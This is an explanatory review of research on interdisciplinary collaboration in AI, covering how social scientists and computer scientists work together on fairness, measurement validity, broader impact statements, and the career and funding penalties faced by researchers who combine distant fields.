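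The researchers determined each author's field from all their publications in the database Semantic Scholar, which gives each publication a field. They grouped these fields into computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and the social sciences and humanities (SSH). Authors with at least 90 per cent of their publications in one group received that label, and everyone else received two. A team was "computer-science-only" if all its members had only the computer science and engineering label. An SSH team had at least one member with an SSH label and none with a natural science label. Teams that covered all three groups formed a separate class.

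Two assistants marked which of about 1,000 sentences had societal content, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. A sentence counted if it mentioned an ethical value, such as fairness or privacy, or a public issue, such as misinformation or climate change. The researchers trained a program on these examples and ran it over the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all the papers. On test sentences, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers also had a language model state each paper's main research question, and used the same program to classify that question as societal or not.

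SSH teams devoted 20.9 per cent of their sentences to societal matters, compared with 7.8 per cent for computer-science-only teams. The main research question was societal in 35 per cent of papers by SSH teams and 8 per cent of those by computer-science-only teams. Much of the difference in the share of sentences comes from when and where the teams publish. It shrinks from 13.1 to 5.6 percentage points when the year, branch of AI, length and team size are held constant.

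How authors are labelled probably explains some of what remains. Semantic Scholar assigns fields largely from titles and abstracts, so a computer scientist who has often written about elections may have a social science label, and is likely to write about elections again. One author with two labels is also enough to make a team "interdisciplinary", even if everyone on it works in the same laboratory. When Markus and colleagues lowered the threshold from 90 to 75 per cent, which by their account made more teams count as interdisciplinary, the SSH teams' figure dropped to 15.8 per cent, while the computer scientists' figure hardly changed.

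The trend over time is more striking than the difference between teams. The table shows the share of each year's societal sentences that each kind of team wrote. The last row is 100% minus the two shares that Markus and colleagues report.

| Team | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| SSH teams | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| All teams with natural scientists or doctors | 25.3% | 25.0% |

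Computer scientists gained almost exactly what the SSH teams lost. Markus and colleagues found no clear trend in the share of the literature that concerns society, so computer scientists seem to have taken over work from SSH teams without the subject growing. The SSH decline is somewhat less steep than it looks, because the last row includes teams in which social scientists worked alongside doctors or biologists. Social scientists may also be writing as much about AI as before but publishing in their own journals, perhaps because reviewers at technical venues give their methods less credit. The study covers only the technical literature, so the fall means that SSH scholars have become scarcer in the field that builds the systems.

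About one team in four is mixed, although the paper is inconsistent on this point. According to the text, the share of interdisciplinary teams stayed at about 75 per cent throughout, but according to the chart's caption, computer-science-only teams were the majority in every year. Computer scientists working alone devote 7.8 per cent of their sentences to society, and every other kind of team devotes at least 12.5 per cent. If computer scientists working alone had written a quarter of the papers, and papers were of similar length, they could have written at most about 17 per cent of all societal sentences. The reported figure is between 49 and 71 per cent. If they had written three quarters of the papers, their share would be between 53 and 65 per cent, which is within the reported range. The 75 per cent must therefore refer to teams of computer scientists only.

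Counting authors also doesn't show who shaped the work. A sociologist who supplied a survey but never discussed the research question may be listed as an author, while a philosopher who persuaded the team to drop its original plan may appear only in the acknowledgements.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Even researchers who worry about the effects of AI are divided. AI safety researchers work on keeping very capable systems under human control, and many fear catastrophe. AI ethics researchers work on harms such as discrimination and on who should answer for them, and they draw more on law and on science and technology studies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together.

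The study started from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them with 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. This left 6,442 papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The study classified authors the same way, based on their combined papers. It analysed the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

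Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp. However, 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed, meaning neither purely safety nor purely ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report the figure for each camp, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every link that involves a mixed author, so the 83.1 per cent covers only collaborations among the other half. If those authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, roughly half of their links would have stayed inside one. The division is real, but as far as keywords can tell, half of the researchers who publish regularly on these subjects have crossed it at least once.

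Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the camps as fragile. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the camp labels at random over the same network, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most co-author networks depend on a few very prolific people, whatever the subject. Their evidence on distance is stronger, since 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-author steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

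The camps are defined by vocabulary, and most people in both publish at computing conferences, so these findings do not measure the distance between computer science and the social sciences. They do suggest that social research can reach one part of AI without spreading to the rest, because a safety researcher who never works with the ethics camp will seldom meet the ideas about institutions and power that the ethics camp has taken from other fields.

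### Do computer scientists manage well enough alone?

If computer scientists now write most of the societal content, they may no longer need help from other fields. Markus and colleagues looked at three of the most common societal topics in their data: gender and race, language and translation, and medical imaging. Papers by mixed teams generally stayed closer to these topics on average, but computer scientists working without other fields wrote the largest number of closely relevant papers on each. One explanation they offer is the growth of computational social science, which studies social questions with large data sets and programs. Its practitioners may count as computer scientists because of where they trained and publish. In that case, some of the expertise has moved into computing rather than been lost.

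But the program that found the societal sentences measured how often authors mention society, not how well they understand it. Under the coding rules, a paper counts as mentioning society just because it uses political tweets as data. No study has compared the quality of social analysis by teams with and without members from other fields on a large scale. The closest thing to a test of computer scientists on their own came in 2020, when a leading machine learning conference required nearly 1,900 teams to write about the consequences of their research.

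The organisers of the conference, NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering ethical aspects and good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, gathered the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 1 per cent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement had 169 words. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues offer these counts only as a rough guide. The length of the statements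 did not follow the likely social effects of the work very closely. Statements on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, sorted the consequences described in 300 randomly chosen statements into themes. The most common theme they counted was efficiency, in 30 per cent of statements, and many authors treated it as good in itself without saying who would benefit. Bias or fairness came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and effects on jobs in 6 per cent.

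Some statements were specific and well informed. One warned that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies enrolled such people, and could therefore widen health gaps. Others flatly denied any harm, as in "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Nanayakkara and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether "bias" meant discrimination or a systematic error in a calculation, the same difficulty Agre had met with "planning".

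*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The great majority wrote their broader impact statement in under two hours, and almost half of all respondents took under one. Only 16 per cent sought outside help, which may not have come from social scientists.

This does not show that computer scientists are unable to do better. The requirement was new, the official guidance was a few sentences long, and the organisers had told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, so it was reasonable to write a short, positive paragraph. There is also no comparison group of teams with sociologists or lawyers who wrote statements under the same conditions, and those teams might have been just as brief.

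The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT. It discussed deliberate misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Several of the paper's authors had contributed mainly this analysis, which suggests that having staff for the work made a difference. A large company can assign people to it, but that is hardly an option for a doctoral student and a supervisor with a deadline.

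For the 2021 conference, new organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill that page with more technical results.

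## Why do the fields disagree about what counts as evidence?

The word "fairness" causes more confusion than "bias" did in the NeurIPS impact statements. Computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists all want to know whether a system is fair, but they accept different evidence. The best-known case is COMPAS, the criminal-court risk score whose errors helped prompt the turn to tech ethics.

### Turning fairness into a number

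Nobody can observe reoffending directly, because many crimes are never discovered. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, therefore defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Northpointe then gathered details of each defendant's criminal history, associates, drug use and early delinquency from official records and interviews, and used a statistical model to combine them into a score from one to ten.

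A computer scientist who wants to know whether the score is fair has to choose among several formulas. Predictive parity, which resembles calibration, holds if a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in every group. Error-rate balance holds if the program makes mistakes at the same rate in every group, including mistakes about people who stay out of trouble. The invented figures below satisfy predictive parity but not error-rate balance.

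| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest within two years | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label and a new arrest | 300 | 120 |
| High-risk label and no new arrest | 200 | 80 |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the high-risk labels prove right, and the program catches 60 per cent of the people whom the police arrest again. Yet it wrongly labels 200 of the other 500 people in group A, which is 40 per cent, and only 80 of the other 800 in group B, which is 10 per cent. A better programmer could not remove the conflict, because the quantities are tied together:

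F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest, and T is the share of those people whom the program had labelled high risk. F is the share of people without a new arrest whom it labelled high risk, and V is the share of high-risk labels that prove right. If two groups have the same V and T but different p, their F must also differ, unless every high-risk label is right.

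ProPublica, the American news organisation that exposed the racial gap in COMPAS's wrong labels, was in effect testing for error-rate balance. Northpointe answered that a high-risk label was right equally often for Black and White defendants. Both could be correct because they used different formulas.

Both formulas rely on the row that counts new arrests, and a historian of policing would object to that row. Arrest records include false arrests and, as in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' policing example, partly reflect where the police patrol. Neither formula can be used to work out how much of the gap between 500 and 200 comes from false arrests and patrol patterns. Comparing COMPAS with similar tools would not help either. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the scores would probably agree, since the other tools also use arrests in place of crimes.

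### The abstraction traps

Computer science students learn early to use abstraction, which means treating a component as a box defined by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness researchers draw the box around the model and leave out the courts and firms where people are treated well or badly. They describe five resulting errors, which they call traps.

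The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. At a bail hearing, the outcome that matters is whether the defendant goes home, which a judge decides. Judges sometimes follow the model's risk score and sometimes ignore it, and they may depart from it more often for one race than for another. If they do, a vendor's promise to keep racial disparities below some limit fails, even if the mathematics is sound. A researcher could find this out by interviewing judges, but not from the model's test data.

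Lawyers are most likely to notice the formalism trap, which is to treat a formula as the full meaning of a concept. American regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring that compares the acceptance rates of two groups and treats a ratio below 0.8 as suspicious. An employer that accepts 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.6. Computer scientists turned this rule into a definition of discrimination, but in the legal doctrine that Selbst and colleagues describe, the ratio is only the first step in a case. The employer may answer that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. The employer's reasons also matter. Firing people because of their race is illegal, while firing the same people for another reason may be legal, and a formula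 based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two.

Programmers also value code they can reuse anywhere, which leads to the portability trap. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa after French engineers designed them for a development project. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. A fairness module can fail in the same way when a developer moves it from hiring to the courts. An employer who interviews a weak candidate loses a little time, but a wrong high-risk label can keep someone in jail.

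The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour around a new tool. Judges have at least seven recognised reasons to punish, among them deterrence, rehabilitation and locking up dangerous people. A risk score covers only how dangerous a person is, so judges who see it every day may come to give danger more weight than the other reasons.

Designers who start from a tool never ask whether anyone needs one. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap, and ask whether "failure to appear" in court is partly a proxy for poverty. If defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the bus fare, a court might gain more from paying the fare than from predicting who will be absent.

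These examples show that each error can happen, but not how common the errors are or whether designers who know about them build fairer systems.

### Construct validity

A warning about context is hard to act on, but Jacobs and Wallach restate much of it in terms that an engineer can check. In their terms, a construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as risk or teaching ability, and its operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into a number. The procedure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. It has construct validity to the degree that its results capture the construct.

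Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model used to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. A score that changes that much in a year is unreliable and can hardly be measuring how well he teaches. But a reliable score can still be invalid. The health-care program could have given a patient the same score every time and still been wrong, because it treated low spending as a sign of good health.

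In these terms, the historian is objecting that a count of arrests is a poor operationalisation of crime, and the lawyer that a hiring ratio leaves out part of what discrimination means. Engineers can answer such objections with a better measure or a narrower claim. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe is different, because each side had measured what it meant by fairness. Predictive parity ensures that a score means the same thing whoever receives it, and error-rate balance ensures that the burden of mistakes falls equally. Jacobs and Wallach call this a debate about values, and object that mathematical language hides the debate from the defendants it affects.

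### Measuring harm from chatbots

Chatbots make measurement harder because they write about any subject and people disagree about what is wrong with the results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating chatbots poses the same kind of problem social scientists have faced for over fifty years with concepts such as ideology and democracy. They adapt a framework from political science and apply it to one harm, text that demeans social groups.

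Evaluators begin with the background concept, which is everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text. They narrow this to an explicit definition. They choose particular groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and search social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for signs that a reader can observe, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. The score for a reply x is then a sum of counts:

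D(x) = n₁(x) + n₂(x) + … + n_k(x)

where n_i(x) is the number of times pattern i occurs. A reply that twice likens old people to animals and once to a disease scores 3. Only now do the evaluators build the measuring instrument, which consists of instructions, trained annotators and a procedure for adding up. Applying it to a sample of replies produces the measurements.

Writing the definition down first lets people who cannot read code argue with it. For example, the sum counts comparisons with an animal and with furniture as equally demeaning, and a member of the group may disagree. Wallach and colleagues then suggest seven ways to question the result.

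| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the idea and nothing else, and does the procedure follow the definition? | People with disabilities say that the list should include calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Do the results match those of trusted measures of the same thing? | Compare the counts with those of a program trained to find the same patterns |
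| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of other things? | Check that the counts do not simply follow hostile or gloomy language |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts outside the definition? | Check whether high counts come from prompts that mention the groups |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers already know? | Check whether demeaning replies draw complaints from users |
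| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | A filter built on it may block members of the groups who want help writing about their own lives |

Developers of AI benchmarks often don't define what they are measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, describe a stereotype only in general terms and leave crowdworkers to decide, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Tests of ability have similar faults. Some scores for mathematical reasoning rise with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

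Evaluators have been slow to change. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses the same theory to question the use of language models as judges, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation. Wallach and colleagues offer an argument and a worked example, but no trial showing that evaluators who use the framework do better than others. They also say that evaluators can use it without consulting a social scientist, though they recommend consulting one for high-stakes measurements.

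### How safety and ethics researchers rate studies of people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out how closely such disagreements follow the lines between fields. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Of those surveyed, 32 called their main area technical, 26 sociotechnical (which includes psychology and human-computer interaction), 25 governance and 10 normative (mostly philosophy).

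The groups agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Each group said it would like to do more of every kind of study than it does. Respondents preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, but showed no significant preference between numerical research and interviews.

Bo and colleagues described four risks to researchers from different fields: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions, and human extinction. The researchers rated how useful several methods would be against each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some methods involved people, such as tracking programmers' test results over time, and others did not, such as an automated benchmark. For a serious and present risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods with people about 0.74 points higher than the others, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. This gap shrank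 by 0.38 points for less serious risks and by 0.33 for distant ones. On these estimates, technical researchers would prefer methods without people only for a risk that is both minor and distant, and then by about 0.3 points. Governance researchers came in between, and their difference from the sociotechnical group may be due to chance.

Respondents also rated how much various obstacles had kept them from studying people, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, with no significant differences between the fields. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had lost a grant and dropped a study of people working with AI that would have cost $300,000. Worries about careers averaged only 0.93, though some junior researchers felt them strongly.

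Technical researchers were less certain than sociotechnical researchers about how to run studies of people (uncertainty scored 1.9 against 0.87) and had a stronger preference for existing data (1.7 against 0.71). Both groups scored 1.1 on doubt about whether studies of people are useful or robust. These answers suggest that the two fields differ more in how familiar they are with the methods than in how much they trust them.

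Recruitment probably made the agreement look stronger than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the fields together, and added people through social media and searches for prominent authors. About 71 per cent of respondents worked in universities and 7.5 per cent in industry. Technical researchers who think interviews are a waste of time are less likely to attend such a conference or answer a survey about interviews. Bo and colleagues, who all do research with human participants, infer that the real divide is wider than they measured. This is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. Recruitment may also have attracted unusually committed sociotechnical researchers, which would have widened the measured gap.

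### The computer scientists' complaints

One complaint is that critics seldom supply a requirement that developers can build to. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, cite design workshops at which computing students were open to ideas from the humanities but struggled to fit them to a field that expects results. Selbst and colleagues partly support the complaint, conceding that nobody can design for every social circumstance and that a tool fitted to one court will not transfer to another. They advise developers to include at least one social element in the design and to state which parts of the system a claim of fairness covers. A developer can act on that, for example by recording how often judges override the tool's score for defendants of each race and restating the fairness guarantee so that it applies to the judges' decisions. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical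 Systems* applies a similar analysis to a tender for a recommender system in public employment services, the document that specifies what engineers are to build.

The complaint is stronger against construct validity. A team that must decide this week whether to release a model wants a pass mark, but Wallach and colleagues admit there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. They say only that the standard should rise with the stakes.

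The fields also disagree about small samples. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers, while a sociotechnical one insisted that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". A simple calculation supports both views. If a chatbot's tone offends one user in five, the chance that ten randomly chosen users include at least one who is offended is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If it offends one in a hundred, the chance is about 10 per cent. So ten interviews will probably uncover a common problem and will probably miss a rare one. They also give only a rough estimate of frequency. If two of the ten object, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 56 per cent. Yet a single person can show that a list of demeaning phrases is incomplete, as the example of "inspirational" does, and evaluators can then count how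 often the phrase occurs.

Studies of people are also slow, and developers update their models so often that a study may describe a version nobody uses any more. One interviewee recalled a colleague who ran large human-subject studies and longed to go back to benchmarks, which yield a good result in a few months. The extra time does not guarantee quality either. A governance researcher called existing experiments on people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed".

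Bo and colleagues reply with the example of explainable AI, which tries to show people the reasons for a model's outputs. Its researchers assumed that seeing these reasons would help people make better decisions. When others tested this, explanations sometimes led people to rely too much on the model and decide worse. Because a finding like this is about people, it can still hold after the tested version of the model is replaced. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", their word for adding participants to a study for show.

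Both sides complain about words that change their meaning. For computer scientists, "fairness" has no fixed meaning because philosophers and lawyers have never agreed on one definition. According to work cited by Cushing and colleagues, scholars in the arts, humanities and social sciences feel that technical researchers "co-opt" their terms without involving them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists can measure fairness without settling its meaning for good, as long as they state which meaning they are measuring.

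### Measuring and interpreting

Defining a term settles disputes in which both sides want to measure the same thing. It can also show that a seemingly technical dispute is about values, so that defendants and legislators can join in. But it does not help when one side doubts that measurement is the right aim.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) make this case for the humanities in *Computational hermeneutics*. Hermeneutics is the theory of how people interpret texts and other cultural objects. Most AI tests assume there is a correct answer and score a model by how close it comes. Kommers and colleagues argue that a letter, a song or a talk with a friend has no such answer, because its meaning depends on the context and several valid readings may conflict. They compare asking whether a chatbot's story is "right" to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. People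 can give reasoned judgements, but these depend on their starting assumptions. Kommers and colleagues want evaluators to repeat tests, involve people, and examine the cultural setting as well as the output.

The same circle of scholars had already set out a wider programme in *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish "interpretable" AI, whose workings people can inspect, from "interpretive" AI, which would handle ambiguity and several points of view. They want humanities scholars to help design such systems from the start, instead of criticising finished ones. They also say that much of interpretation is hard to formalise, and that some of it may need protection from computers. A computer scientist could fairly object that this leaves unclear what to build.

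Their evidence is thin. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that put humanities scholars on its technical teams and produced a competitive model. But DeepSeek did many other things as well, so its success does not show what the scholars contributed. Their claim that models were stagnating because they all resembled one another has also held up poorly, because similar models have since improved greatly. The argument about meaning does not depend on either claim.

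Suppose a chatbot calls a wheelchair user "inspirational", and one annotator marks the reply as demeaning while another sees a compliment. Under the framework of Wallach and colleagues, the evaluators would run pilot studies to find such disagreements, then clarify the definition or the instructions. For Kommers and colleagues, merging the two readings loses something that the evaluators should have kept. Both responses are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. A company needs a stable rule for labelling replies if it wants to compare this month's model with last month's, but to decide how its chatbot should speak to disabled people, it needs to know why some people find the reply demeaning.

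In the essay *Interpretivism and AI*, Friese (2026), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, objects to using one name for both measurement and interpretation. Friese's example is computational grounded theory, which adapts a method of building theories from line-by-line reading of interviews and field notes, and is presented as a way to "measure meaning". Friese argues that measurement may help interpretation but has a different goal. Researchers who measure try to remove personal bias. Interpretive researchers assume that this is impossible, and instead examine how their position shapes the findings. Friese does not think measurement is inferior, and blames qualitative researchers for treating "positivism", the search for general laws of social life, as a bad word. Some researchers now present measurement as interpretive to avoid being called positivist.

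The two kinds of work can still share a project. Friese used counting to decide which of a large number of academic texts to read closely. A group led by the sociologist Noortje Marres studied YouTube videos of people testing self-driving cars, first mapping by hand what was going on in a few videos, then running a partly automated analysis of many more. The group found that YouTube's infrastructure had affected the results. A researcher who wanted to remove bias would try to correct for that, but Marres's group treated it as part of what they were studying.

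## Do careers and grants penalise work across fields?

Members of a joint team have to decide where to publish, but their employers reward different kinds of publication. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with yearly deadlines, where papers are short, most have several authors, and reviewers decide within months. Sociologists and political scientists write longer journal articles, which often take a year or more to appear. In history and other humanities, getting a permanent post often depends on writing a book alone.

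Suppose a computer scientist and a historian of policing write a paper about the arrest records used to calculate a court's risk score. If a leading machine learning conference accepts it, the computer scientist gains a publication that computing departments will recognise, perhaps one of three that year. The historian's colleagues may never have heard of the conference, and a hiring committee may struggle to tell who did the archival work. If they choose a history journal instead, the historian gains an article but still needs a book, and the computer scientist waits a year or two for a paper that few colleagues will read. Even if they respect each other's methods, they might decide that the project is too risky for their careers until they have permanent posts.

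Some partners find joint work easier because they can publish in the same places. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote a computer scientist whose partner in public health is happy to publish at AI conferences, but who says that in many other disciplines "that would not be okay".

Formal assessments can make matters worse, as *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) argues by comparing innovation studies with business and management. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations* (2022) argues that counting citations may be no better, because people outside universities partly determine the value of interdisciplinary work. Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines*, want reviewers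 of AI research to require authors to "justify why only one discipline was applied". Their paper sets out principles but gives no data on how much the present system disadvantages anyone.

### Grant applications

The clearest evidence of a penalty comes from Australia. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals, successful and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme funds basic research in every subject, including the arts.

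Applicants choose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and give each code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the codes in a tree, much as biologists arrange species, and scored each proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even mixture of very distant fields). A project joining biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one joining biochemists and geneticists. With d for this score, their fitted curve gives the chance of success as

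P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

The chance of winning a grant is 20.5 per cent at d = 0, 17.4 per cent at d = 0.5 and 14.7 per cent at d = 1. An applicant at d = 1 would have to submit about 1.4 times as many proposals as one at d = 0 to win the same number of grants.

The gap remained after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main field, the number of codes and the university. They also considered whether a mixed proposal gets the average success rate of its fields. If it did, mixing would lower the success rate of strong fields and raise that of weak ones, but it lowered the rate for most fields.

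They could not observe the quality of the proposals, so they could not tell bias from weaker applications. Reviewers may lack the expertise to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or the proposals may be less focused. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, favours the first explanation and adds that specialists may be unable to judge how a team plans to integrate its fields. The National Academies' *How Funding Organizations Can Facilitate Interdisciplinary Research* lists other obstacles that applicants in the United States had complained of, including short deadlines, page limits and pressure to understate costs. Page limits are harder on a team with two sets of methods to explain.

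### Papers and citations

The 2005 volume that contains that chapter recommended many ways to support interdisciplinary research, but the sociologist Erin Leahey was frustrated that it never documented any benefit. Her frustration led to a study, which she describes in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017). The study, *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), traced almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles.

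They measured how far each article's references spread across fields with the integration index:

I = 1 − Σ s_ij p_i p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of references that go to fields i and j, s_ij is the similarity of the two fields from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over every pair, including each field with itself. If different fields had no similarity, the integration index would equal the diversity index that Wahle and colleagues used for language processing. If an article divides its references equally between two fields, its diversity index is 0.5 whatever the fields are. Its integration index is 0.45 if their similarity is 0.1, as it might be for chemical engineering and anthropology, and 0.10 if their similarity is 0.8, as it might be for chemical and civil engineering.

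Leahey and colleagues compared a scientist at the 20th percentile of interdisciplinarity with one at the 80th. The more interdisciplinary scientist published 24 articles instead of 26 and received 297 citations instead of 253. These citation figures leave out the effect of publishing fewer articles, and including it made the total effect on citations slightly negative. Citations also varied more, with more hits and more flops. A hiring committee that counts articles would see a small loss, while one that looks at how often they are cited might see a gain.

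The loss of articles seems to come from delays before peer review, while people learn each other's concepts and work out a shared plan. In a small survey, interdisciplinary teams reported less clear communication and more trouble generating ideas, though the differences were only marginally significant. Scientists who kept working with the same co-authors lost fewer articles. Peer review itself did not seem to be the cause. At two journals with 711 of the articles, the more interdisciplinary ones took no longer to get through review. Among drafts the scientists had posted online, those later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest.

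Distance between fields mattered more than their number. When Leahey and colleagues counted fields without regard to similarity, scientists who drew on more fields published more. Those who wrote separate papers for different fields also published more. The penalty therefore fell on people who combined distant fields within a single paper, which integration requires. It almost disappeared in fields where mixing is already common.

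Most of these articles had passed peer review, which makes it hard to see what reviewers had rejected. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) also includes rejected papers, in a sample of 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals between 2018 and 2022. Each manuscript has two scores on the integration index, one based on the subjects in its title and abstract and the other on the fields of its references.

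Manuscripts with topics one standard deviation broader (a typical distance from the average) were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while those with references one standard deviation broader were 0.9 points more likely. Broad references also removed much of the disadvantage of a broad topic. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary favoured both kinds of breadth.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that authors writing for a journal in one discipline should keep their topic within that discipline and cite widely. This is sensible advice for an individual career but less helpful for technology assessment, where the question usually crosses fields. An article on a new method for risk scores can cite a few criminologists and remain a computing article, but an article on what happens in court when judges see the scores spans several fields whatever it cites.

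The effects are small but may be understated. Xiang and colleagues excluded about 95,000 submissions, mostly because they found no matching record in a public database, and papers that were never published are the least likely to have one. Physics journals also receive few papers that join the physical and social sciences.

### Why the results differ

The researchers used "interdisciplinary" to mean several things. *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (2018) notes that there is no agreed definition of interdisciplinary research or way to measure it, so the construct validity problem applies here too. Xiang and colleagues observe that studies tend to find a penalty when they measure interdisciplinarity by the fields that applicants declare, as Bromham and colleagues did, and a benefit when they measure it by references. Two declared fields may leave reviewers unsure which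 standards to apply, whereas a reference list mostly shows what the authors have read.

The studies also look at different career stages, and the early years appear to be the riskiest. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They ranked them by the share of references in their earliest papers that fell outside the main discipline, and treated a publishing career as over after five years without a paper. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent had stopped publishing within eight years. Among those ranked below the top 10 per cent but within the top 75 per cent, it took more than twenty years for half to stop.

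Researchers who have also held a temporary post come up for tenure, the American review that leads to a permanent job, about eight years after their doctorate. The timing fits the complaint that tenure committees reward work within one discipline, though the exits also include people who moved to a company and stopped publishing. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped publishing earlier than people in the middle, so a narrow start was risky too.

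Among those who stayed, researchers who had started broad became narrower in their first years, while those who had started narrow became broader. Berkes and colleagues think established scientists can take risks that newcomers cannot. This leaves the next generation with fewer supervisors who have long experience of working across fields.

In Britain, researchers who work across fields do well at winning grants if they stay in research long enough. The country's seven research councils, each covering its own group of subjects, awarded 44,419 grants between 2006 and 2018. One analysis paired 709 researchers funded by at least two councils with 709 who were funded by only one and had a similar record up to 2010. From 2011 to 2018, the first group won more and larger grants, although their papers had at first received fewer citations than those of comparable colleagues.

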